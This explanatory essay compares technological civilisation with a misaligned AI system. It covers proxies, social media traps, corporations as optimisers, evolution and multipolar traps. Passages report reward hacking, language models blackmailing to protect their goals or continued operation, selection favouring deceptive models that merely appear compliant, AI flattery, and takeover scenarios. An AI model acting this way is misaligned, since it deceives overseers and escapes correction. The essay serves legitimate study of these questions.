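# Misalignment between human values and technological civilisation

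## What it would mean for a civilisation to be misaligned with people

Civilisational misalignment is a lasting gap between what a technological civilisation rewards and produces and what the people in it value. Technological civilisation here means the linked system of industry, markets, states, science and machines on which most people now depend. The word "misalignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it describes a system that pursues something other than what its makers or users wanted. Some writers now apply it to whole societies, arguing that people have built markets, states and habits whose ends few people share, and that over the long run these will degrade human nature and the living world. The Arab News opinion article *Humanity's alignment problem* compares modern societies to a badly designed building that looks spectacular but is under growing stress,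 because technologies scale faster than institutions.

The smartphone is a small example, because many people find it useful but use it more than they would like. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 American adults from May and June 2026. In it, 53% said they spent too much time on their phones and 3% said too little, while 73% said the phone helps them stay informed. In the past year, 45% had tried to cut back, but only a quarter of those thought they had been very or extremely successful. The figure for social media is similar. *Are Americans spending too much time on social media?* (Dsouza, 2025) reports that 47% of Americans worried that they spent too much time there.

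Part of the explanation is users' own habits and problems with self-control. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that habit plays a role. Another group got an app with optional daily limits that they could set themselves. In that group, 89% used the limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. Using an economic model based on these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time participants spent on social media. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements and do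 not represent the country, but the estimate rises when the sample is reweighted to match national demographics.

A user with perfect self-control can also be stuck. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok for four weeks. Active users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, but would have paid $24 on average to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, quit together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6.

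Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a free product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what the person gets from not using it. The person uses the product as long as u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X), but would be better off if it did not exist whenever u(1, X) is less than u(0, 0), the value when nobody has it. Both conditions can hold at once if being left out is bad enough. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures put the average cost of being left out at $79 over four weeks ($55 plus $24). Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they ran the same experiment on map and navigation apps, users placed a positive value on the apps' existence, so the method does not find a trap in every product. The main weakness is the sample, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms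 more. Social media may not be the only case. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a summary of the same research, 91% of iPhone owners would prefer a new model every other year to one every year, though the question was hypothetical, with no money at stake.

Whether anybody intended this is disputed in the case of social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case that a young woman had brought over harm to her mental health. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors also found that the companies knew of possible harm to minors, failed to warn users adequately, and acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Both companies said that they would appeal, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*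 (2026) reports that the trial court let the verdict stand in June. Still, a company can know about a harm without intending it, since the harm may be a side effect of pursuing revenue.

### Proxies and optimisers

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's aim gets lost between the user and the stock market. A person wants meaningful connection with others. The recommender system, the software that picks what appears on the screen, measures "engagement". The company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each of these measures is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody values. School test scores are a proxy for education, and Edelman and colleagues note that once politics centres on raising scores, nobody states the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

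Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. A school that drills its pupils for the test can raise its scores without teaching them more. The failure usually comes late. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in AI training. High scores go with real quality at first, until strong pressure to raise them pushes the system towards unusual outputs that score well for superficial reasons. In the mathematical model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy for the true goal causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about that goal. If the agent's capabilities are kept low enough, though, some proxy exists that leaves things better than they were. If anything similar holds for profit or economic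 growth, a good record under mild pressure is weak evidence about what happens under strong pressure, though the pressure may never get that strong.

An optimiser is any process that searches for or selects outcomes scoring high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection is the standard example, since it produced eyes and wings without a plan. Corporations are a more contested example. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* takes up the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of companies as "slow AIs" that people have given an overriding command to increase profit. The people inside a company often object to what it does, but the problem does not depend on what they think. Research reviewed in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) finds that the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for widens with optimisation pressure,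 and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Someone who calls a civilisation misaligned is claiming that something similar has happened in a much larger system. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) connects the two problems by arguing that AI built within an economy whose goal is endless growth is likely to pick up that goal.

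### Institutions, people and nature

The general charge contains three claims that writers often conflate: that institutions stop serving people, that institutions alter people to fit them, and that the system damages the living world. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

The TikTok students illustrate a failure of institutions alone. Their values seem intact, since they can say what they would prefer and put a price on it, but the market gives them no way to get it. Their complaint also has nothing to do with nature. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), failures of this kind can arise wherever one party acts for another, and a system that serves a firm's shareholders well may serve everyone else it affects badly.

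If institutions shaped what people wanted and then gave it to them, a survey would find no gap between what people wanted and what they got. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who want less than they otherwise would because they have adapted to having few opportunities. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems, which may change the preferences people use to evaluate them. But many changes in values are welcome, as when societies that had accepted slavery came to reject it. Edelman and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that people would endorse after reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Anyone who says that technology is degrading people has to show which kind of change is happening, and that is much harder than showing that people have changed.

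Evolutionary mismatch is harm that arises when traits evolved in one environment meet a very different one. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, helps where food is scarce and does harm where it is plentiful. The trouble here is that human bodies have *not* changed to fit, so evidence for mismatch is not evidence that anyone has altered human nature, though habits and values can change while biology stays the same. Mismatch also takes some work to establish. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* criticises the habit, at least a century old, of assuming that a wide range of conditions are "diseases of civilization", and calls for explicit tests. One test is whether the condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the old. Since nobody can examine the old environment directly, researchers compare industrial populations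 with present-day subsistence societies, which are only a rough stand-in.

A civilisation could give its people long and satisfying lives, leave their values alone, and still clear the forests, because its people wanted cheap timber and cared little about forests. In practice, harm to nature and harm to people may share a cause. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, blame industrialisation both for the loss of biodiversity and for moving most people into cities that differ fundamentally from the habitats in which humans evolved. Damage to nature is misalignment with *people* if people value nature or need it. If they do neither, the objection has to rest on the worth of nature itself, which, as Gabriel points out, an account based on human interests may miss altogether.

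### Wants, reflective values and wellbeing

So far "what people value" has meant several different things: what people want, as their choices show; what they would endorse on reflection; and what is good for them, whether they want it or not. The case of social media shows how much our judgement of a civilisation depends on which meaning we use.

The platforms do well by the standard of wants, since people open the apps many times a day and most users would give them up only if paid. But many people also say they use their phones too much, and many took up voluntary limits when Allcott and colleagues offered them, so the platforms do badly by the standard of reflection.

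The answer is unclear by the standard of wellbeing. In the same experiment, people who were paid to cut back reported a wellbeing gain of 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, so they could have missed slower effects. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. They conclude that overuse does not show that social media harms people overall. The trap result weakens that argument, because the usual estimates measure how much money a person would need to quit while everyone else stays.

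None of the three standards is safe to use alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects anything they really value. Gabriel adds that people can want things out of addiction, or want to see others harmed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends the more moderate position that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of values but should not themselves be the target.

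Asking what people would want on reflection removes some of these errors, but somebody has to decide what counts as being fully informed, and a well-informed person can still want something cruel or self-destructive. Wellbeing seems a firmer standard because people widely agree on goods such as health, security, education and friendship, but it does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and future people count. It also lets a critic overrule people's considered views about their own lives.

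A more radical objection comes from *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), which argues that humanity has no coherent objective and that war, colonialism and environmental destruction are persistent features of human behaviour. If so, there is no clear set of "human values" for a civilisation to betray. This seriously weakens sweeping claims of misalignment, but it affects narrower ones much less. TikTok can be misaligned with the students who use it but would pay to be rid of it, whether or not they agree with the rest of humanity about anything.

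### The main views and what divides them

Several schools of thought have offered explanations of what has gone wrong, or denied that much has.

- Competition forces people to sacrifice what they value or lose to rivals who will, a process that the essayist Scott Alexander named Moloch in 2014 and that *Alignment at Large* extends from markets to culture.
- The economist Robin Hanson worries about cultural drift, in which shared values change in ways that selection no longer corrects.
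- On the gradual disempowerment view, institutions have served people because they needed them, and AI will remove the need.
- Critics of technology such as the French thinker Jacques Ellul, and more recently the popes, see the root in a habit of judging everything by efficiency, which turns people and nature into material.
- Some philosophers hold that human nature deserves protection from deliberate redesign, while others see nothing sacred in it.
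- Defenders of technological civilisation reply that it has served people better than anything before it, and that its faults are repairable.

Four questions separate these positions. The first is how people have fared. Defenders base most of their case on the gains people have made, and a critic who accepts those gains must argue either that they will not last or that they are measured by the wrong standard. The second is what is happening to the natural world, which can alarm even someone who is optimistic about human progress.

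One fear is that societies could lose the ability to change course through lock-in, a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to reverse. An example would be a worldwide dictatorship with surveillance so complete that no opposition could form. Addictive apps are nowhere near that. The verdict against Meta and YouTube and the recent American legislation on app design show that societies can still respond, although there is not yet proof that either changes much.

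An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the underlying notion as extinction or ruin that is both total and irreversible. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would qualify. It is harder to say whether a stable and comfortable civilisation would qualify if its members had stopped caring about most of what people now care about, because scholars dispute the definition.

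## How the comparison with AI alignment works and where it fails

AI researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts, and people who call a civilisation misaligned have borrowed from both. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an outer alignment problem, the gap between what programmers intend and the objective they give a system, and an inner alignment problem, the gap between that objective and the one the trained system pursues. They illustrate the inner problem with a hypothetical program that is rewarded for reaching doors and trained in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may head for the doors, or it may have learned to head for red things. In the second case, it will still navigate mazes well but will go to the wrong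 place.

Writers who compare companies with AI are describing an outer alignment failure, in which people wanted useful goods but set up firms that pursue profit. Those who compare human beings with AI are describing an inner alignment failure, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants but produced people who want sugar and sex. People are the designers in the corporation analogy and the faulty product in the evolution analogy.

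| | AI system | Corporation | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Engineers | Legislators, founders, investors | None, only natural selection |
| Objective | What the engineers intend | Goods and services that improve lives | None that anybody holds, though selection favours passing on genes |
| Proxy | Score in training | Profit | Hunger, a taste for sugar, sexual desire |
| Training environment | Training data and tests | Markets where firms earn money mainly by serving customers | Small groups with scarce food |
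| New environment | Use in the wider world | Markets where firms can also shape habits and laws | Supermarkets and contraception |
| Means of correction | Retraining or switching off | Law, rivals, pressure from staff and customers | Culture and choice, with genes changing only over generations |

The comparison is weakest in the rows for designer and objective. Engineers can say what they wanted from an AI system, but nobody wrote down what the market economy was for. A critic therefore has to judge it by the values of the people living in it, who disagree with one another.

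### Companies as misaligned optimisers

Tim Maly gave a blunt version of the corporation analogy in 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He was responding to a scenario where people press a button whenever an AI gives a right answer. The AI behaves well until it has enough power to kill everyone and have the button pressed without them. Its goal was close to helping people but not the same. Maly suggested that profit may have been similarly close to human good. For a long time companies made money by creating new products and improving their customers' lives, and then they became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. He granted that profit-seeking firms had added a lot of value. He also attached "about a million caveats" on racism, sexism and colonialism, which make it hard to say that the earlier period was good for people in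 general.

Companies with very different aims can behave alike. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, points out that a brewer and a life insurer both need revenue, because a firm without it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means. Firms usually earn revenue by selling what they make, but they can also get it by changing the rules. Stross's main example is the car. Cars need fuel, roads and laws against jaywalking, and carmakers and their allies lobbied for an environment that suited them. In the 1960s the British transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw cuts to the railways while he owned shares in a motorway construction company.

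Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, is more interested in the people who run companies. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Such a machine lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. Executives presumably have this ability, but he argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

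A simple model shows how a company can serve people well and then badly without changing its goal. Suppose a platform divides its effort between features that users endorse and compulsive features that keep them on the app against their better judgement. Putting x units of effort into endorsed features produces 2√x hours of use, and putting y units into compulsive ones produces 0.5y hours. The platform maximises total hours, 2√x + 0.5y, but the value to users is endorsed hours minus compulsive hours, 2√x − 0.5y.

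Endorsed features have diminishing returns. Once the platform has put x units of effort into them, further effort adds hours at a rate of 1/√x per unit, while effort on compulsive features always adds half an hour per unit. The platform therefore puts all its effort into endorsed features until 1/√x falls to 0.5, at x = 4, and all further effort into compulsive features.

| Total effort | x | y | Total hours | Value to users |
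|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Up to 4 units, hours and value rise together, so anyone who studied the platform at that stage would conclude that hours are a perfect measure of value. With 10 units, putting everything into endorsed features would have produced 6.3 hours and a value of 6.3. The platform instead gets 0.7 more hours, and its users get 5.3 less value.

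The result depends on the numbers. If compulsive features yielded less than about 0.32 hours per unit, a platform with 10 units would build none of them. If compulsive hours were worthless to users but not harmful, value would level off at 4 instead of falling. Anyone who applies the model to a real industry therefore has to show that exploiting people stays profitable after serving them has become difficult, and that compulsive hours do harm. A levy on the revenue from compulsive hours is one possible remedy in the model. At 40%, it would cut the platform's return on those hours from 0.5 to 0.3, and a platform with 10 units would then put all its effort into endorsed features. The regulator would have to be able to tell compulsive hours from endorsed ones.

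### How companies differ from AI systems

Chiang concedes that corporations do not operate autonomously. A company needs its staff to turn up, and staff can refuse an order, resign, leak documents or vote for politicians who will regulate their employer. An AI system might need nobody's cooperation. This is probably the most important difference, though Stross gives reasons to doubt that it protects people much. A company keeps employees only while they do their assigned jobs, and it can replace even a chief executive who damages it. He adds that companies relied entirely on human staff for their first century and a half but are now automating quickly. If companies stop needing people, as writers on gradual disempowerment expect, this difference will shrink.

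A company is also less single-minded than the machines in these stories. Stross lists several agendas that a firm pursues at once: its stated purpose, profit, expansion into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does not optimise for anything, although its designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle. A company arguably meets this definition, since its managers set targets and compare plans against them.

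Unlike an AI system, an economy has no one who sets a goal for the whole. Stross describes carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as an ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents, as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. This ecosystem counts as an optimiser only in the broader sense, which requires only selection among competing firms. That doesn't make the harm any smaller, but it does change the remedy. Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but there is no single place where anyone could change an economy's goal.

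Governments can regulate companies, as they have with cars. Stross recalls that brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. He credits legal requirements with making modern cars safer. He also describes two ways regulation fails. Industries capture their regulators, often because the only people who understand a technology have worked for the firms that sell it. The law also lags behind technology. The European rule on website cookie notices arrived in 2011, when tracking methods that did not use cookies were already widespread.

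Research on AI suggests another way oversight can fail. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that human control can favour systems that appear to comply or that evade control, even without deliberate deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models alignment testing as selection on a population of AI models. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value. Only combining better evaluators with adaptive tests improved all three of the study's measures. Although this research models AI and not firms, a fixed rule for companies plausibly has the same weakness as a fixed test, because the firms that do best under it may be those that have learned to satisfy its wording.

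Chiang also uses the likeness to argue that technologists fear a ruthless superintelligence because they run their own companies ruthlessly, and that their fears can be sincere without reflecting a real threat. Scott Alexander's 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the likeness but rejects the inference. Alexander would expect an advanced AI to resemble evolution, capitalism and electoral politics in some ways, because each of them pushes relentlessly towards one thing. But a fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argues, and nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible. He also notes that the worry about AI began with people such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, before Silicon Valley took it up.

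Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, which is true of most of the essay. But Alexander is right on the narrower point, because what a fear reveals about the people who hold it is poor evidence of whether it is justified. The likeness between companies and AI does not show that AI is dangerous either. Companies have done serious harm without destroying civilisation, but this is reassuring about AI only if AI systems turn out to depend on people as much as companies have.

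The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to keep the two problems apart for practical reasons. Their August 2026 essay, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, describes an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend longer with each patient, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. Market incentives determine which happens, and no improvement to the software would change that. They propose remedies including taxes, stronger antitrust enforcement and legal duties to people other than majority shareholders. But the line between the two problems is sometimes hard to draw. They class AI flattery as a technological problem, yet they say it arises because developers choose to train models that please users, which looks like a matter of incentives as well.

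### Human beings as the misaligned product of evolution

The evolution analogy came up in earlier discussions of AI, and Hubinger and colleagues set it out carefully in 2019. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, get by on routines that selection has built into them. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which lets people do things that were never selected for, such as building computers. But people mostly pursue goals other than genetic fitness, so when circumstances change they can do very badly by that measure, for instance by deciding not to have children.

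Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares based a forecast on this analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Robin Hanson summarises the argument in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, someone who knew only how natural selection worked would have found it very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener) or sex with contraception. In the same way, they argue, training an AI does not let anyone predict what it will want once it is far more powerful. Their slogan is "You don't get what you train for" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*).

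This is a lot to rest on an analogy. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect theirs to survive intense scrutiny, and that they offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a failure can occur. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* says the book barely justifies the step from human tastes to AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which also appeared on the blog of Mechanize, an AI company with a stake in the question, objects that the argument is not based on evidence and offers no theory that data could refute. The critics are right that one case of training going wrong cannot show how often it will go wrong.

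Evolution also differs from AI training in specific ways. Engineers can keep rewarding the same thing, while the traits that selection favours change with the environment. In England, selection favoured dark moths over light ones when soot blackened the cities, and light ones again when the air cleared. Engineers can also inspect a system's behaviour and retrain it, whereas selection cannot correct a person's desires during their lifetime. Contraception is also a less clear example than it looks, because people limited the size of their families long before modern methods existed, sometimes by infanticide. Selection left them wanting to have sex, have children and look after the children they had, and that mixture of desires may produce small families in modern conditions. Even so, engineers reward only what they can measure, and a more capable AI is likely to meet situations further from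 its training.

Some writers draw the opposite lesson from evolution. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, human intelligence succeeded enormously by evolution's own measure, because it greatly increased the number of copies of human genes. That is true so far, but the success may not last if conditions change. The program in the maze would also have had a perfect record until somebody changed the doors. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that any sufficiently intelligent social being may come to adopt certain moral norms because they make cooperation stable. If so, AI that evolved under conditions relevantly like ours might share some human values without anyone building them in. That is a big assumption, because an AI system that did not need to cooperate with people would not face those conditions.

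An AI can be dangerous without having strange desires. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* discusses simulated tests in which language models resorted to blackmail when their goals or continued operation were threatened. The paper places blackmail on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties, all of which appear throughout the human writing that the models learn from. On this account, the models are extending familiar human behaviour, though the paper does not claim that they will always do so and notes that they tend to be cooperative in ordinary conditions. If the paper is right, AI misalignment and civilisational misalignment are connected as well as similar, because an AI trained on a society's records also learns how its members treat each other when power is unequal.

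Applied to civilisation, the evolution analogy explains how companies can sell people the satisfaction of a desire without the benefit it used to bring, but it does not show that this is bad. Natural selection has no interests that contraception could harm. Someone who drinks a soda sweetened with sucralose gets the sweet taste without the calories and may be happy with that. Lower reproductive fitness does not by itself show that people are worse off, because that depends on their health and wellbeing.

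### Whether values can be a target at all

Both analogies assume that there is a correct target and that the problem is missing it. Schmer-Galunder (2026) disputes this in *Culture in the Code*, an article on anthropology and AI. She identifies three assumptions in alignment work: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and express them as quantities, that these quantities capture what matters, and that values are suitable to optimise once they are defined precisely enough.

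One of her examples is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of the Balinese cockfight. A man may stake a large part of his annual income at even odds on a bird that is plainly outmatched. An observer who inferred values from behaviour would conclude that he was bad at gambling or did not mind losing money. Geertz argued that the bet expressed the man's loyalty to his allies and saved face. Geertz also learned this by watching people, so behaviour is still useful evidence, but he had to know what the bet meant to those who made it.

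Her other main example is a historical case of optimisation from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to manage forests for timber alone. They planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth, which destroyed the habitat of birds, insects and game. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became a world standard for the next century. But the soil deteriorated, and disease and storms did more damage. Foresters eventually had to add fertiliser and insecticide and bring back birds artificially. As in the platform model, the measure and the thing it stood for rose together at first. Unlike in the platform model, the decline took several generations to show, so others had copied the method widely before anyone could see the mistake.

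Schmer-Galunder's criticism also applies to the platform model. The model defines value to users as endorsed hours minus compulsive hours, so a company that maximised this figure would be maximising another proxy. The formula implies that more endorsed time is always better, even if it crowds out sleep or friends, and it counts an hour with a sick relative as equal to an hour of enjoyable videos. A better formula would fix some of these faults but still leave out whatever its designers had not thought of.

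This is not a reason for societies to stop measuring, because a company that has no measure of what its users value will still have a measure of its profit. Schmer-Galunder concedes that anthropological fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is an impractical way to guide AI, and she calls for better measures that include the conditions for long-term flourishing. She also wants the affected communities to have more say in defining their values. The optional time limits that Allcott and colleagues gave to social media users are a modest step in this direction, because each user chose a limit, so the researchers did not have to decide how much an hour on the app was worth.

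## The view that competition and cultural selection steer civilisation

Nobody sets the goals of an economy or a culture, but some companies, laws and customs last while others disappear. Several writers think this selection explains where a civilisation is heading better than anybody's intentions do. Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom, among others, fear that competition is too strong, while Robin Hanson fears that competition between cultures has become too weak to eliminate bad customs.

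### Multipolar traps

Alexander's 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*, uses "Moloch" as a name for multipolar traps, in which each competitor must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those who do. The name comes from a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames the miseries of modern civilisation on Moloch, an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children.

Alexander gives fourteen examples. In one, a clothing manufacturer in a highly competitive industry would like to pay its workers more, but it would have to raise its prices and would go bankrupt. In another, rats colonise an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Once the island is crowded, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more surviving offspring, and after enough generations no rat makes art, even though the rats never decided that art was worthless.

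Some traps are easier to escape than others. Alexander also imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. Every citizen could hate this system and still obey it. But if they all stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, so one well-timed announcement might free the country. The clothing manufacturers would need somebody to keep enforcing an agreement to raise wages, because each of them could still profit by breaking it.

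### A trap with ten players

Suppose ten companies each have a costly safeguard, such as a filter that keeps waste out of a lake they share. A company that drops its safeguard gains 5, but the harm costs each of the ten companies 1. If k of the other nine have dropped theirs, a company ends with −k if it keeps its safeguard and 5 − (k + 1) = 4 − k if it drops it. Dropping the safeguard therefore leaves a company 4 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten drop their safeguards, each ends with 5 − 10 = −5, whereas each would have had 0 if all had kept them.

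| Companies that drop the safeguard | Result for each that keeps it | Result for each that drops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | −20 |
| 9 | −9 | −4 | −45 |
| 10 | – | −5 | −50 |

One conscientious company can do little here. If it restores its safeguard while the other nine do not, its own result falls from −5 to −9, and each rival's result improves from −5 to −4. If six companies keep their safeguards, each ends with −4, which is better than the −5 they would get if everyone dropped them. But the four companies that drop theirs end with 1, so each of the six would rather drop its own too. More generally, if each of n players can gain b from an action that costs every player c, there is a trap whenever b is greater than c but less than n times c.

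The model assumes that the companies cannot make binding agreements, play only once and face no enforced rules. Relaxing any of these assumptions can remove the trap. A fine of more than 4 makes dropping the safeguard unprofitable. Repeated play can also remove the trap. Suppose each company keeps its safeguard until one company drops its own, after which all the others drop theirs for good. The first company to drop its safeguard gains 4 once and then loses 5 in every later round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, it gains nothing overall when 4 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/9. A company that cares about next year nearly half as much as this year would therefore keep its safeguard, if it can see what its rivals do and believes they would retaliate.

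The companies in the model also care only about themselves. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and claims that niceness can win if people are just 95% selfish. On one reading of that figure, each company would give a rival's loss 5% of the weight it gives its own. With ten companies this would not be enough, because the losses of all nine rivals would count for 0.45, against a gain of 4. With more than 81 companies the losses would outweigh the gain, so a little goodwill can be enough when the harm is spread widely. But this only helps while the generous companies are still in business. In Alexander's rat example, the artists left fewer descendants however much the other rats liked art.

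### What keeps the traps in check

Most people do not live like the last rats on the island, and Alexander concedes that societies improve surprisingly often. He gives four reasons. Abundance leaves room for activities that bring no competitive advantage. Physical limits make some kinds of cruelty pointless, since exhausted workers produce little. Markets and elections reward companies and politicians partly for giving people what they want. Finally, people coordinate through laws, guilds, religions and customs that penalise rule-breakers.

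He uses a coffee plantation in Ethiopia to illustrate the protection that markets give. The owners cannot let quality fall too far or their American customers will leave, and they cannot cut wages too far or their workers will. But if the owners find a pesticide that raises the yield and makes customers ill without their knowing why, the market no longer protects the customers. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, it no longer protects the workers either. Writers on gradual disempowerment argue that almost everyone could lose protection in this way. The market never protected a rare bird that nests on the land, unless customers or workers cared enough about it to go elsewhere.

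Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints, because each invention may create a new way to trade something valuable for an advantage. Steam engines, for example, made it possible to gain by polluting the air in the course of running them. He accepts that the internet helps people to coordinate, but doubts this will be enough. He calls the present a "dream time", a phrase borrowed from Hanson, meaning a rare period in which people are rich enough to spend time on art, philosophy and love without losing everything to harsher rivals.

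The examples are good evidence that competition can destroy things everyone values. They are much weaker evidence that it will win in the end, because Alexander chose them to illustrate traps and did not count the traps people avoided or escaped. Technology also makes cheating easier to detect, as when satellites photograph missile sites, and repeated play works in the ten-company model because companies can see what their rivals are doing.

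His remedy is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and acts as a gardener for the whole universe, suppressing any competition that threatens those values. He is also sympathetic to an old argument for monarchy, that a king with no rivals is free to do what is right, though he adds that the result may be a Stalin. But real kings do have rivals, because they depend on generals, officials and tax collectors and have to keep them loyal. An AI gardener might not depend on anyone, but then nobody could remove it if its values turned out to be slightly wrong.

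### Competition among machines

Ten years earlier, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had described where such a process might end. The paper imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because these are more efficient than a whole conscious mind, until nothing conscious is left, although the economy could keep growing. In another, the minds stay conscious but have no leisure. Bostrom suggests that people may enjoy music, humour and conversation partly because these once served to show off their qualities to mates and allies. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort might gain no competitive advantage from these pleasures.

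This depends on whether consciousness and play are inefficient, which nobody knows. Natural selection produced both in humans, so presumably they were once useful or came with something that was. Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities and argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution.

AI researchers have described versions of the problem that do not involve digital people. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects the measurable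 goals to prevail. For example, a police force could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislators could learn to appear to be solving problems.

Competition puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage, which makes stopping harder than it is for a single company that chose its own proxies. In Christiano's story, a state that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when most people agree that society has gone badly wrong.

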